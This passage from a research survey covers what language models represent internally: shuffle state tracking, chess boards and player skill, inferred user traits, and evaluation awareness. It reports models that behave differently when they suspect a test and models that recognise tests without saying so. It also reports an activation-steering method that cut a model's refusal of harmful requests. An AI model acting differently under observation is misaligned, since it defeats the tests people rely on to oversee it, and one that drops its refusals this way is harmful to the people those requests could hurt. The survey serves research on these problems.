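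Li and colleagues used activation patching to tell the procedures apart. They took two sequences that differed only in the first shuffle and ran the model on the second sequence. At one layer, they replaced the activations for the first few positions with those from the first sequence. If the answer changed to match the first sequence, those positions still held the information about the first shuffle.

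In tree models, the replaced stretch had to grow exponentially longer with depth, because the information had already moved further along. In parity-first models, the parity reached the final position within the first few layers. Replacing a stretch of activations in later layers moved the answer towards the right arrangement but left it with the wrong parity. When both sequences ended with the same parity, the results looked like those of a plain tree. These patterns fit the two procedures, though a different procedure could conceivably produce them too. Li and colleagues found no sign of step-by-step updating, or of a fixed-depth method for three objects, although one exists.

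Tree models generally did better on longer sequences. Both kinds were almost perfect up to a certain length and then got worse quickly, but parity-first models still got the parity right at lengths where they no longer got the arrangement right. Changing only the order of the training data could change which procedure a model learned. Pretrained Pythia models tended to learn the tree, and Pythia models trained from scratch tended to learn parity first. Li and colleagues found that training on parity beforehand led models to the parity-first procedure. Next-token training on artificial documents led models trained from scratch to the tree. Some tokens in these documents tended to occur together, but the documents described no shuffling. Documents of random tokens had no such effect.

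### The right parity and a random guess

A smaller transformer may never get beyond the shortcut. In *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, Zhang and Li (2026) trained four-layer transformers with about 3 million parameters on 100-step sequences. After the first few steps, the networks trained on five objects mostly predicted the parity correctly, but their predictions were almost random among the 60 arrangements that shared it. When they got the parity right, they also got the exact arrangement right 1.65% of the time, or about once in 60. With four objects, each parity has 12 arrangements, and the figure was about one in 12.

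These networks had in effect stopped using the order of the shuffles, since reordering the earlier steps hardly changed their predictions. Zhang and Li prove that for five objects, only parity can be determined with certainty from an unordered list of shuffles. If all 120 shuffles are equally likely, the best possible accuracy from such a list approaches one in 60 as the list grows. When they trained transformers on even shuffles only, parity gave no information, and accuracy stayed at chance.

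Depth probably explains part of this, since a four-layer tree that doubles its reach at each layer covers only 16 shuffles. It can't be the whole explanation for four objects, because some fixed-depth transformer should be able to solve that case. Even after five million training updates, a four-object network tracked the exact arrangement for only nine steps. Zhang and Li suggest that the training signal may be part of the problem. Each example pushes the network towards one member of the class, but over many examples these pushes largely cancel out. Zhang and Li tried to counteract this, but the networks did not track the exact arrangement for any more steps, so the cause is still unknown.

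Recurrent networks of the same size went through finer stages. On the 60 even arrangements, all six networks trained at suitable learning rates went through a stage in which they tracked only two of the five objects. Fixing the positions of two objects leaves three possible even arrangements, and the networks' accuracy at this stage was about one in three. All six then tracked all five objects almost exactly, although one later lost this ability.

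Zhang and Li tested whether the networks used this partial record. They replaced the values along three to seven directions in a network's memory with those from another sequence. Over the next 50 steps, 90% to 99.9% of predictions followed the two objects from the other sequence, updated by the new shuffles. Replacing everything else in the memory mostly left the predictions unchanged. In four of the networks, the average memory states for the 20 possible locations of the two objects lay almost exactly at the corners of a regular dodecahedron, and each shuffle rotated the corners onto one another. A partial record can therefore be as orderly and as useful to the network as a complete one.

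### Code that occasionally prints the state

All of these experiments supplied the hidden state as a label. In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) instead trained models to predict the next token in transcripts of Python sessions. The commands shuffle the values of five variables, and occasional print statements reveal part of the current arrangement. Tracking the variables lowers the loss only at the printed values.

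They compared a transformer with DeltaNet, a linear recurrent network. At each token, DeltaNet multiplies its memory by a matrix and adds new information. In the basic version, the matrix can shrink or erase one direction in memory by multiplying it by a factor between 0 and 1. A swap requires a factor of −1, because swapping $x$ and $y$ leaves $x + y$ unchanged but turns $x - y$ into its negative. A second version therefore allows factors from −1 to 1.

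All three networks had about 280 million parameters and trained on transcripts with up to 64 commands and at most eight commands between reveals. On transcripts with 128 commands and a reveal every 16 commands, only the DeltaNet with negative factors tracked the variables reliably, and it did so in all five training runs. Siems and colleagues traced this ability to one head in layer 12 that consistently used a factor close to −1. Restricting that head to positive factors made the predictions much worse, while restricting any other head in the layer had no effect.

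The frequency of reveals also mattered. When Siems and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B, a pretrained transformer, on similar transcripts, it quickly lost the ability to track swaps as the gap between reveals grew from one command to four. With a wider gap, each printed value depends on a longer chain of swaps, which presumably makes the individual steps harder to learn. The model did not learn the task when the transcripts used larger shuffles instead of swaps.

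This suggests that DeltaNet can learn from far less information about the state than a transformer can, but it does not show that transformers cannot learn to shuffle. The transformer trained from scratch had 18 layers, more than enough to combine 64 commands in a tree. Li and colleagues' transformers learned the task from 900,000 sequences with a label after each of 100 steps, while Siems and colleagues used 60,000 transcripts that revealed the state much less often. Linear recurrent networks do not always extrapolate to longer sequences, either. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) reports low accuracy on five objects for every such network tested at four times the training length.

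A real program may swap two variables only when a random number is below 0.5. The network then needs a belief state, meaning a probability for each possible arrangement, and these probabilities have to be rescaled to sum to one each time the program reveals a value. A linear memory cannot do this rescaling as it goes. Siems and colleagues give examples in which the unscaled numbers halve with every cycle of swap and reveal until the computer rounds them to zero. A network that tracks a known arrangement perfectly could therefore fail to track the probabilities of different arrangements.

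### Objective, architecture and data

DeltaNet learned to track state from next-token prediction, so that objective does not prevent tracking. Training on direct labels instead does not guarantee it, since Zhang and Li's transformers were given the correct arrangement at every step and still learned only parity.

Architecture affects state tracking even when the objective and data are the same. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* introduces StateBench, which tests four kinds of change to variables, from setting a value once to swapping two values. Transformers with 275 million parameters, trained to predict the next token on sequences of up to 256 changes, learned to track variables that are set or overwritten. They did not fully learn swaps, even at the training lengths. Gated DeltaNet, a later version of DeltaNet, learned swaps at those lengths,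 and with negative factors it could track them through sequences about ten times as long.

Increasing model size can narrow such gaps. Walker and Lyons (2026), in *CHESS-WORLD-MODEL*, trained four architectures to output the full chess position after every move of 10 million human games. At about 3 and 8 million parameters, the recurrent networks did much better than the transformer. At about 40 million, all four got at least 99.95% of positions in new human games exactly right. On random legal games of the same lengths, their scores ranged from 96.6% to 99.0%, so most of the remaining errors had not shown up in the human games.

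Pretrained models provide the clearest evidence that training data matters. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* tested Olmo-3, a transformer with 7 billion parameters, and Olmo-3-Hybrid, which combines attention with recurrent layers that allow negative factors. Both scored at chance on swaps at every length. Depth cannot be the main obstacle, because the shortest tests had only eight changes and a three-layer tree would have been enough. Small hybrids of the same kind learned swaps when trained on them directly, so ordinary text probably contains too few long chains of swaps whose results it later states. The stronger models Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash did well with overwritten variables, but fell to chance on swaps once the input reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens.

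## Chess players and chatbot users: inferring who produced the text

The writer of a text is part of its hidden world state, because different people continue the same text differently. A strong chess player and a weak one choose different moves in the same position, and an expert and a child give different explanations of how the heart works.

Suppose that half of all games come from strong players, who find the best move 80% of the time, and half from weak players, who find it 40% of the time. A network that ignored the difference would do best by giving the best move a probability of 0.6 every time. But strong players are twice as likely to find the best move, so after three in a row the odds that the player is strong are 8 to 1, and the probability that the next move is also the best one rises to 0.76. Compared with the network that ignored strength, a network given the player's strength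 from the start would have a loss about 0.12 bits lower per move on average, so training should push a network towards estimating strength. The estimate never becomes certain, however, because the moves are only evidence of the player's strength, whereas they fully determine the position of every piece.

### A chessboard from human games

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two transformers to predict the next character in records of 16 million games that people played on the website Lichess. One network had 8 layers and 25 million parameters, and the other had 16 layers and 50 million parameters. A record looks like "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3" and does not include the players' skill levels.

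The Othello network that Li and colleagues had trained on human games represented the board poorly, and Karvonen suspected that its training set was too small. The Lichess set is about 120 times larger. The larger network trained on it made legal moves 99.8% of the time, and linear probes identified the contents of each square with 99.6% accuracy, compared with about 75% for probes on an untrained network. As in Othello, the probes worked with pieces labelled "mine" and "yours".

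The untrained network is a weak baseline, because chess notation reveals more about the board than an Othello record does. "Nf3" means that a knight is now on f3. It omits where the knight came from, so a model mainly has to track which squares have become empty. A rule that recorded the last piece to arrive on each square would probably score well above 75%.

The editing experiment tests this kind of fact. In 5,000 positions, Karvonen found a piece that the network was about to move and subtracted the probe's vector for that piece on that square, as if the piece had vanished. Of the moves the larger network then made, 92% were legal on the altered board, compared with 41% without the edit. Part of this improvement could come from the network avoiding the deleted piece. But only 85.4% of the edited network's moves were legal on the real board, so at least 6.6% were legal only on the altered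 one, such as a queen move to the square of a deleted pawn. Without the edit, at most 0.1% of moves were of this kind. The edited network therefore treated the square as empty, though the edit also made its record of other pieces less accurate.

### How strong the players are

Karvonen took each player's strength from their Elo rating, the standard measure in chess, which Lichess stores separately from the moves. A linear probe on the larger network's activations between turns 25 and 35 distinguished players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% on an untrained network. This test left out the hardest cases, since most players in the data have ratings between 1550 and 1900. When the probe estimated the rating itself, its average error was 150 points, compared with 215 on an untrained network.

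Neither comparison includes a baseline that uses only simple features of the moves, such as the choice of opening or the number of pieces lost, though these could reveal a good deal about a player's strength. Better evidence comes from editing the networks' activations. Karvonen averaged the activations over 2,000 games between strong players and 2,000 between weak ones, and used the difference between the two averages as a "skill vector". The table shows how adding or subtracting this vector changed the networks' results in 5,000 games against the weakest level of Stockfish, with a draw counting as half a win.

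| Network and starting position | No edit | Towards strong | Towards weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal start | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 16 layers, after 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 8 layers, normal start | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 8 layers, after 20 random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

Damaging a network can easily make it play worse, although the networks here still made legal moves more than 98% of the time. An improvement in play is much harder to explain that way. The largest improvement came in games that opened with 20 random moves, as the theory predicts. Such a game looks like one between very weak players, so a good predictor should expect more bad moves, and the strength probe classified 99.4% of these games as weak play. Pushing the activations towards strong play restored much of the network's ability, so it could have found better moves all along.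 The improvement was smaller in normal games, where there was less lost ability to restore.

In the larger network, a vector taken from the probe worked almost as well as the averaged one, raising the score after random moves to 42.2%. The network therefore seems to use roughly the direction that the probe reads. It is hard to say whether that direction represents "these players are strong" or "expect good moves", and the two may be equivalent for predicting chess.

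### Role-played chatbot users

A chatbot might likewise estimate who is writing to it. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, looked for such a "user model" in the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2-Chat. They needed conversations in which the user's traits were known, so they had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat write 13,900 of them. For example, they asked for a conversation with a man and added the instruction "Make sure the conversation reflects this user's gender."

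They trained two kinds of linear probe. For the *reading* probes, they appended the words "I think the gender of this user is" (or another attribute) to the conversation and used the activations at the last token. For the *control* probes, they used the activations at the end of the user's last message, just before the chatbot replies.

Garg later computed floors for the same conversations from counts of short sequences of words and letters. The table compares these floors with the probes and includes the results of Chen and colleagues' steering experiments.

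| Attribute | Floor from word counts | Floor across generators | Reading probe | Control probe | Steering with reading probe | Steering with control probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 88% | 98% | 96% | 90% | 100% |
| Gender | 92% | 76% | 94% | 91% | 80% | 93% |
| Education | 97% | – | 96% | 93% | 87% | 100% |
| Socioeconomic status | 96% | 90% | 97% | 95% | 93% | 97% |

All the reading probes score within the floor's margin of error, and all the control probes score slightly below it. Word counts from the user's messages alone do about as well as counts from the whole conversation. The probes' accuracy therefore doesn't show that Llama-2-Chat has a user model. It also doesn't rule one out, because the floors are so high that even a probe that detected a user model could score only slightly above them.

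The conversations may also contain cues that have little to do with age or gender. When Garg trained the word-count classifier on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama-2-Chat's, its accuracy fell to between 76% and 90%, so some of the cues are specific to one generator's style. GPT-4's classifications, which Chen and colleagues used to check the labels, matched the assigned age group in only 88% of conversations. A classifier that matches the labels 98% of the time is probably using patterns in how the generators responded to each prompt, as well as signs of age that a reader would recognize.

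Chen and colleagues also tested the reading probes on 19 real people who asked the chatbot for advice on clothes, travel and exercise. After six turns, the probes' average accuracy for age, gender and education was 78%. This is weak evidence that the probes work on data without written-in cues, because the sample was very uniform. All 19 had at least a college degree, and 17 were between 18 and 34. Someone who always guessed "adult, female, college-educated" would have averaged about 86%, if the two oldest participants were under 65.

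### What steering adds

The steering experiments provide separate evidence because they don't depend on how accurately the probes read attributes. Chen and colleagues wrote 30 questions per attribute whose answers might depend on the user, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. They pushed the chatbot's activations in opposite directions, such as towards "female" and "male", and had GPT-4 match the two replies to the two users. With the control probes, GPT-4 was right 93% to 100% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

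So pushing Llama-2-Chat's activations along certain directions changes its replies to suit a kind of user. Vocabulary could explain some of this, because a push that only made words about women more likely would also pass the test. It less easily explains other effects, such as a change in the chatbot's answer about travel to Hawaii. The chatbot first offered direct and connecting flights, but after a push towards low socioeconomic status, it said there were no direct flights.

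The experiments don't show whether the chatbot sets these directions by itself during a conversation. The participants' sessions provide some informal evidence that it does. One man got suggestions for dresses while the dashboard showed that the probe had classified him as female, and Chen and colleagues saw several such cases in which a wrong reading matched the chatbot's behaviour. A more systematic test is to remove the signal and see whether the reply changes back. Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, did this in five models using pairs of conversations. One conversation in each pair contained demographic cues but never stated the user's identity, and the other was neutral. The strength of an internal signal correlated with how much the cues changed the model's recommendations, at up to 0.87. Removing the signal could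 suppress the effect of the cue, often better than a prompt asking the model to ignore demographics. How well they could remove one attribute without disturbing others depended heavily on the model and the attribute.

### Real people who were not playing a part

Cues chosen by researchers are probably stronger than those in ordinary messages. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) used more than 34,000 conversations between chatbots and real people, who had reported their own age, gender, education and other attributes and had not been asked to write in character.

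Linear probes on two chat models, with 8 and 12 billion parameters, mostly did slightly better than guessing in some of the later layers. With two equally common groups, the best scores were around 70 out of 100, compared with about 50 for guessing. English proficiency, the attribute most visible in the wording, was the easiest to predict. Asking a model directly did not work better. Kimi K2.6, a much larger model, did better than always naming the most common group for only two of seven attributes, gender and English proficiency.

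Neplenbroek and colleagues then added questions about salaries, benefits, law, medicine and politics to the end of the conversations. Where recommended salaries differed significantly between groups of users, the gap between the most distinct groups averaged only about $360, while individual conversations could change the recommendation by up to $20,000. The topic of a conversation affected the recommended salary more than the user's group did. In Gemma's answers, recommendations for two users from the same group differed by $1,494 on average if they had discussed the same topic, and by $1,678 if they had not. For users from different groups, the figures were $1,508 and $1,681. Conversations about luxury travel raised the recommended salary, and conversations about looking for a job lowered it.

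This fits with the steering results. A chatbot can respond strongly when researchers push its activations far along a direction, even if ordinary conversations hardly move them that way. The low probe scores also don't prove that the models are bad at estimating their users, because nobody knows how high the scores could be. A conversation about recipes may not reveal the user's age, however good the reader. In chess, by contrast, the probe had at least 25 turns of evidence that bore directly on the players' strength.

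Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues report in *user awareness in frontier models* (2026) that leading models can identify certain people from their writing style alone. When the apparent user was a well-known AI researcher, models including Claude Sonnet 5 could become less suspicious of potentially harmful requests, though the effect varied by model and person.

### The model's own answers about its user

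A user model could be wrong about the user and still shape the replies, as the man who got suggestions for dresses found. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, therefore ignored users' real attributes and studied what a model would answer if someone asked it about the user. Their method, *belief self-distillation*, works as follows:

1. Show the model a conversation and ask it multiple-choice questions about the user. Record the probability it gives to each answer.
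2. Take the activations $h$ at the last token of the conversation, in one layer, before any question. Compress them from 4,096 numbers to 128 with a learned matrix $A$, giving $v = Ah$.
3. Ask a second copy of the model the same questions without showing it the conversation. Add $Bv$ to its activations, where $B$ is another learned matrix.
4. Adjust $A$ and $B$ until the second copy's answers match the first copy's. The model itself doesn't change.

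The second copy can learn about the user only through the 128 numbers, so those numbers must contain what it needs to reproduce the answers. Holmov and colleagues used about 58,000 texts, roughly half of them real chats and half adversarial prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. They asked about 13 attributes. Five were demographic (gender, continent, education, politics and income), and the other eight included the user's intent, emotional state and trust in AI.

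The table gives results for three chat models. The first two columns show how well linear probes predicted each model's own answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. Random vectors scored 0.32. The other columns show how often an edit switched an answer about the user, for example from male to female.

| Model | Reading, original activations | Reading, 128 numbers | Edit through the 128 numbers | Edit to original activations | Random edit |
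|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.70 | 0.67 | 78% | 21% | 13% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.72 | 0.68 | 51% | 38% | 27% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.70 | 0.66 | 44% | 21% | 15% |

The compressed record keeps nearly everything that a linear probe could read from the original activations, and editing it has a much larger effect. Part of this advantage comes from the training, which searched for directions that change the answers to these same questions. The edits were also imprecise. In Llama, an edit aimed at one attribute changed 37% of the answers about the other twelve. Random vectors are a weak baseline, and word counts might also predict the model's answers quite well.

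Holmov and colleagues also trained probes on prompts that began with an explicit cue, such as "I don't have much money." These probes scored at least 0.98 on similar prompts but only 0.39 to 0.43 on real chats and adversarial prompts, barely above chance. A probe that has learned to recognise a cue can therefore miss most of what a model would output about users who give no such cue. This is another reason to be cautious about the role-played conversations.

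In the most consequential test, Llama-3.1-8B refused 98% of a set of harmful requests, but only 62% after Holmov and colleagues pushed its record of the user's intent from "adversarial" towards "benign". Random pushes of the same size, and a push from "female" to "male", lowered the rate to 87%, so about 25 percentage points of the drop were specific to the intent direction. They conclude that the model's record of the user affects whether it refuses. But adversarial users in their data are mostly people making harmful requests, so the same direction could encode how harmful the *request* is. The directions for intent, trust, tolerance of errors and hostility were also almost the same (average similarity 0.91), which suggests one broad distinction between ordinary and suspicious prompts more than four separate facts about a person. Testing harmless requests from users with a history of hostile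 messages, and harmful requests from friendly users, would help to separate the two explanations.

### Models without post-training

Chen, Neplenbroek, Holmov and their colleagues all studied chat models, which may have learned to adapt to users during post-training, so Karvonen's chess networks are the clearest evidence that prediction alone can produce an estimate of the author. Karvonen also mentions a 2017 result in which researchers trained a recurrent network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. A linear probe on that network classified reviews as positive or negative more accurately than any earlier system. A reviewer's opinion is a fact about the author, though the words of the review usually make it plain.

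Existing experiments on large base models test only parts of the question. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) compared models' predictions of how different demographic groups would judge something, with and without a description of the group in the prompt. The description improved predictions for 10 of 11 base models but only 5 of 12 post-trained models, and on average it made little difference to the post-trained ones. This shows that base models can use information about who is speaking when the prompt states it, but not that they infer it when it is missing.

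In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) tested whether probes could tell human writing from AI writing in six base models and their post-trained versions, using German chat messages, newspaper articles and textbook summaries. The probes succeeded in every model, but word counts did at least as well. The signs of AI writing also differed between kinds of text. In the Gemma and Qwen models, a probe trained on newspaper articles tended to label human chat messages as AI and AI ones as human, so these models have no single "written by an AI" direction that works for every kind of text.

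When Laubrock asked the models directly, they made little use of this information in their answers. Many answers were close to chance, and some models rated human texts as more AI-like than AI texts. Post-training made the answers less accurate in 14 of 18 comparisons. Adding about 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to one base model's fine-tuning data improved its answers about newspapers and textbooks but reversed them for the chats, as one would expect if it had learned the signs that apply to news. However, the prediction objective rewards continuing each text in its own style, so a base model could use the difference between human and AI writing to do that and still be unable to say which is which.

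## Test or real use: a distinction nobody set out to teach

Prompts differ in purpose as well as author. Some come from people who want help, and others from developers or outside testers who want to measure the model. Here, *evaluation awareness* means that a model's internal state differs between these two kinds of prompt, whether or not the model mentions the test or behaves differently because of it.

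Developers rely on tests to decide whether to release a model, and a test is informative only if the model behaves much the same way in ordinary use. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) report in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that awareness of evaluations has already influenced the results of some alignment tests. Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026) cite an earlier finding in *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* that models mention a possible test in about 3% to 6% of their answers, and that they refuse harmful requests 3 to 18 percentage points more often in those answers. They warn that such comparisons can overstate the effect, because the prompts that lead models to mention a test are often ones that models tend to refuse anyway.

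### Why predicting text might produce it

Pretraining text contains exam papers, quizzes and published benchmarks, which are sets of questions that developers use to test models. Suppose a text begins "Which gas do plants absorb?" In an exam paper, the next line is probably "(A) Oxygen". On a forum, it is more likely to be a reply or a remark about homework. A network that distinguishes the two cases predicts the next line better, so training favours some internal record of the kind of document. Pretraining text also includes papers, news and fiction about tests of AI systems, and a network could learn from these what such tests look like.

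This argument gives no reason to expect a base model to represent itself as the exam taker, since people wrote most of those exams for students.

### A direction from 16 pairs of prompts

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They started from 16 pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they describe real use or a test, such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". At each layer $\ell$, they took the activations $a_\ell$ at the last token and averaged the differences:

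$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16}\left(a_\ell(x_i^{\text{use}}) - a_\ell(x_i^{\text{test}})\right)$$

A new prompt's score is how far its activations lie along this direction. They scored prompts from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, and from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They measured how well the scores separated the two sets using the *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen test prompt scores as more test-like than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. At the best layer, all six models reached an AUROC above 0.7, while random directions gave about 0.5 at every layer.

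The random directions are a weak control. A direction and its opposite are equally likely to be drawn, and their AUROCs add up to 1, so random directions average 0.5 whatever the prompts are. Only their spread is informative, and it was small. This shows that an arbitrary direction doesn't separate the two sets, but it doesn't show what the successful direction responds to. The best layer was also chosen for having the highest of several dozen scores.

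One model, Nemotron, gives a reason for doubt. Its last token separated the two sets only in the first few layers. When Heidari and colleagues averaged over all tokens instead, the middle layers separated the sets the wrong way round, with an AUROC of about 0.3. They conclude that the separation is real but its sign depends on the benchmark. A direction that represented "this is a test" should have the same sign on every benchmark.

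### Before and after post-training

The developers of OLMo 3 released versions from each stage of training, so Heidari and colleagues could see when the separation appeared. It was already present in both the 7-billion- and 32-billion-parameter base models. It grew during supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, and then stayed about the same through preference training and reinforcement learning.

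They also compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The directions from the three later stages were almost identical (at least 0.998). The base model's direction had a similarity of 0.72 to these in the smaller model and 0.83 in the larger one. Unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so fine-tuning seems to have adjusted an existing direction. However, all of these directions came from the same 16 pairs, so some of the similarity may only mean that fine-tuning did little to change how the model represents words like "user" and "evaluator".

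Bharadwaj and Kirk used 444 safety prompts to measure how often OLMo 3's reasoning mentioned a possible test at different stages of training. At the end of pretraining, only about 1.2% of its reasoning texts did. The rate was much higher during supervised fine-tuning, fell sharply after preference training, and rose again by about half during reinforcement learning. The first rise probably came from the fine-tuning data. It included example answers to 6,735 safety prompts, written by the model DeepSeek-R1, and 21% of them mentioned a possible test. OLMo 3 therefore had many such remarks to copy, even if nobody had meant to teach them.

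In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of the testing organisation Apollo Research argues that models' awareness of being tested emerges in training and is not an accident of badly designed training tasks. He cites Anthropic's report that Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned tests more often as training went on, reaching about the same level as Claude Sonnet 4.5 despite a different training procedure. But two models from one company may share a lot of data, and the OLMo results show how much the data can matter.

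### A weak link to what models write

Heidari and colleagues compared the internal signal with what the models wrote. They collected three answers to each of 1,000 MASK prompts and had GPT-5.4 rate them from 0 to 3 for signs of awareness. In every model, at least 93.9% of answers got a 0. The rank correlation between a prompt's score along the direction and the rating of its answers stayed below 0.19 in absolute value at every layer. In four of the six models, the peak correlation was lower than the peak for random directions.

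The correlation could not have been high, because so few answers mention a test. If a share $p$ of answers mention one, the rank correlation can reach only about $\sqrt{3p(1-p)}$, even for a score that ranks all of those answers above the rest. This limit is 0.39 for Qwen3-32B, where $p$ is about 5%, and only 0.07 for Nemotron. The measured peak for Qwen3-32B was 0.188, about half its limit, but random directions reached 0.134. The comparison with random directions is therefore better evidence of a weak link than the low correlation itself.

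Pushing activations along the direction made several models mention tests more often. This is unsurprising because the direction was built from phrases like "AI evaluator", and it doesn't show that the direction affects answers to ordinary prompts.

A model can also identify tests when asked but rarely mention them unprompted. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite results from the UK AI Security Institute for two versions of Claude. When the institute asked after an interaction, Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of tests, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned a test unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

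### Larger models and earlier layers

The first probing study, *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025), used a single model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. It found a direction that separated test prompts from ordinary ones with an AUROC of 0.816. Prompt length alone scored 0.584, and a count of special characters scored 0.598, but these are weak baselines because neither uses the words in the prompt. The direction also classified some real users' maths questions as tests when they resembled benchmark problems.

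*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) applied the method to 15 models and reported that the signal grows with model size, following a power law. That analysis left out the Qwen models, which did not fit the trend. It also measured only the distance from 0.5, so a direction that pointed the wrong way counted as a success.

*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) tested more sizes within each family and found no steady growth. In Gemma 2, the best AUROC fell from 0.756 at 2 billion parameters to 0.586 at 27 billion. In Qwen 2.5, it rose and fell between 0.69 and 0.79. The highest score, 0.873, came from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, which did no better than chance when Manek asked it directly. Manek found no sign that the models had memorised the test questions,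 but could not rule out that pretraining text about AI evaluation in general had influenced the results.

The position of the best layer changed more clearly. In Qwen 2.5, it moved from the last layers at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters to the first layers at 14 and 32 billion. Manek suggests that larger models may encode the distinction more abstractly and so make it available in earlier layers. For the 14-billion-parameter model, a simpler explanation is that the best score reflects only which words appear in the text. That score came at 2.1% of the model's 48-layer depth, which is the first layer. Manek recorded the residual stream as it entered each layer, so each vector recorded at the first layer depends only on its own token. Averaging a score over these vectors amounts to a weighted word count. This count reached an AUROC of 0.754, not far below the 0.816 that Nguyen and colleagues got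 on the same set of questions.

### The same request in another format

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, varied the format of prompts separately from their purpose. The ordinary prompts came from real chats, and a language model rewrote some of them as benchmark questions, for example with four answer options. The test prompts were either benchmark questions or opening lines from MuTual, a set of dialogues for testing reasoning. The table shows how often probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct classified each kind of prompt as a test.

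| Probe's training data | Benchmark questions | Dialogue lines from a test set | Real chats | Real chats rewritten as benchmark questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions and real chats | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All four kinds | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The first probe had learned to recognise the format. The second had probably learned the style of MuTual, although it appears to have learned the purpose of the text. It identified every opening line of a MuTual dialogue as part of a test, even though those lines give little sign of this. It could also have learned the style of the model that rewrote the chats.

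Neither probe classified any prompt from AdvBench or HarmBench, two sets of harmful requests, as a test. But the direction that Nguyen and colleagues used had classified most prompts in three of four sets of deception tests as test-like. Whether safety tests are classified as tests therefore seems to depend on both the probe and the test.

Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, asked 37 open models directly whether prompts came from tests. On ordinary transcripts, the best model had an AUROC of 0.714. Instruction tuning added 0.05 to 0.17, and a tenfold increase in size added only about 0.07. But instruction tuning also teaches models to answer questions, which could account for part of the gain. On Devbunova's prompts, where format no longer reveals the purpose, the best score was 0.622, and some models that had done well on the ordinary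 transcripts fell to chance.

When Nayan and colleagues reworded the prompts, probes kept an AUROC of at least 0.98, even where the models' own answers became much less accurate. But rewording preserves the topic, so a classifier based on topic words might have stayed accurate too.

More recent models are better at telling tests from real use when asked, though they again rely partly on style. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) found AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.89 for 12 models. The identity of the model that had written an ordinary transcript explained 11.25% of the variation in how test-like other models rated it, although it should have made no difference. All the models rated transcripts by Claude Opus 4.5 as the least test-like.

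None of these studies rules out an explanation based on simple features of the text. Heidari and colleagues come closest, because their 16 pairs keep topic and style fixed. But they tested the resulting direction on MASK and WildChat, which differ in topic, style and length, and compared it only with random directions. A fairer baseline would apply the same procedure to static word vectors, using the same 16 pairs to find the direction and scoring the same prompts.

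### Exam-like text and the model's own situation

A model can learn about its situation only from its input, so if it can tell a test from real use, it must be relying on some feature of the text. It is unclear whether the model only recognises that the text looks like an exam or also infers that someone is testing it. Donnelly and colleagues counted remarks of both kinds in the reasoning of Qwen3.5-27B, which has had post-training.

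| Source of prompts | "This is a test question" | "Someone is evaluating me" |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 34.5% | 0.0% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 43.0% | 2.5% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 0.5% | 14.0% |
| SG-Bench (attempts to get around safeguards) | 6.0% | 29.5% |
| WildChat (real conversations) | 7.5% | 9.5% |

When given exam questions, the model often mentions an exam but almost never says that it is itself being evaluated, and the pattern reverses for harmful requests. Remarks about being evaluated are not a reliable sign of a test either, since they appeared more often in real conversations than on MMLU. Some of those users may have been testing the chatbot's limits, and the model may make these remarks in response to suspicious requests in general.

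Donnelly and colleagues then built a version of this model whose answers show whether it treated a prompt as an evaluation. This let them check a probe against individual prompts, whereas earlier researchers knew only which dataset a prompt came from. A direction derived from the same 16 pairs that Heidari and colleagues used did about as well as guessing, and none of the other methods was reliable. The methods were derived from the unmodified model, so the changes made to build the new version could explain some of the failure.

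The main evidence for base models is that OLMo 3 separates MASK from WildChat, but it could do so by representing only the kind of document. A representation of the model's own situation would have to be the same for an exam question, a harmful request and a casual message whenever all three came from testers. None of these studies looked for such a representation in a base model's activations.

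## What the cases have in common and how they differ

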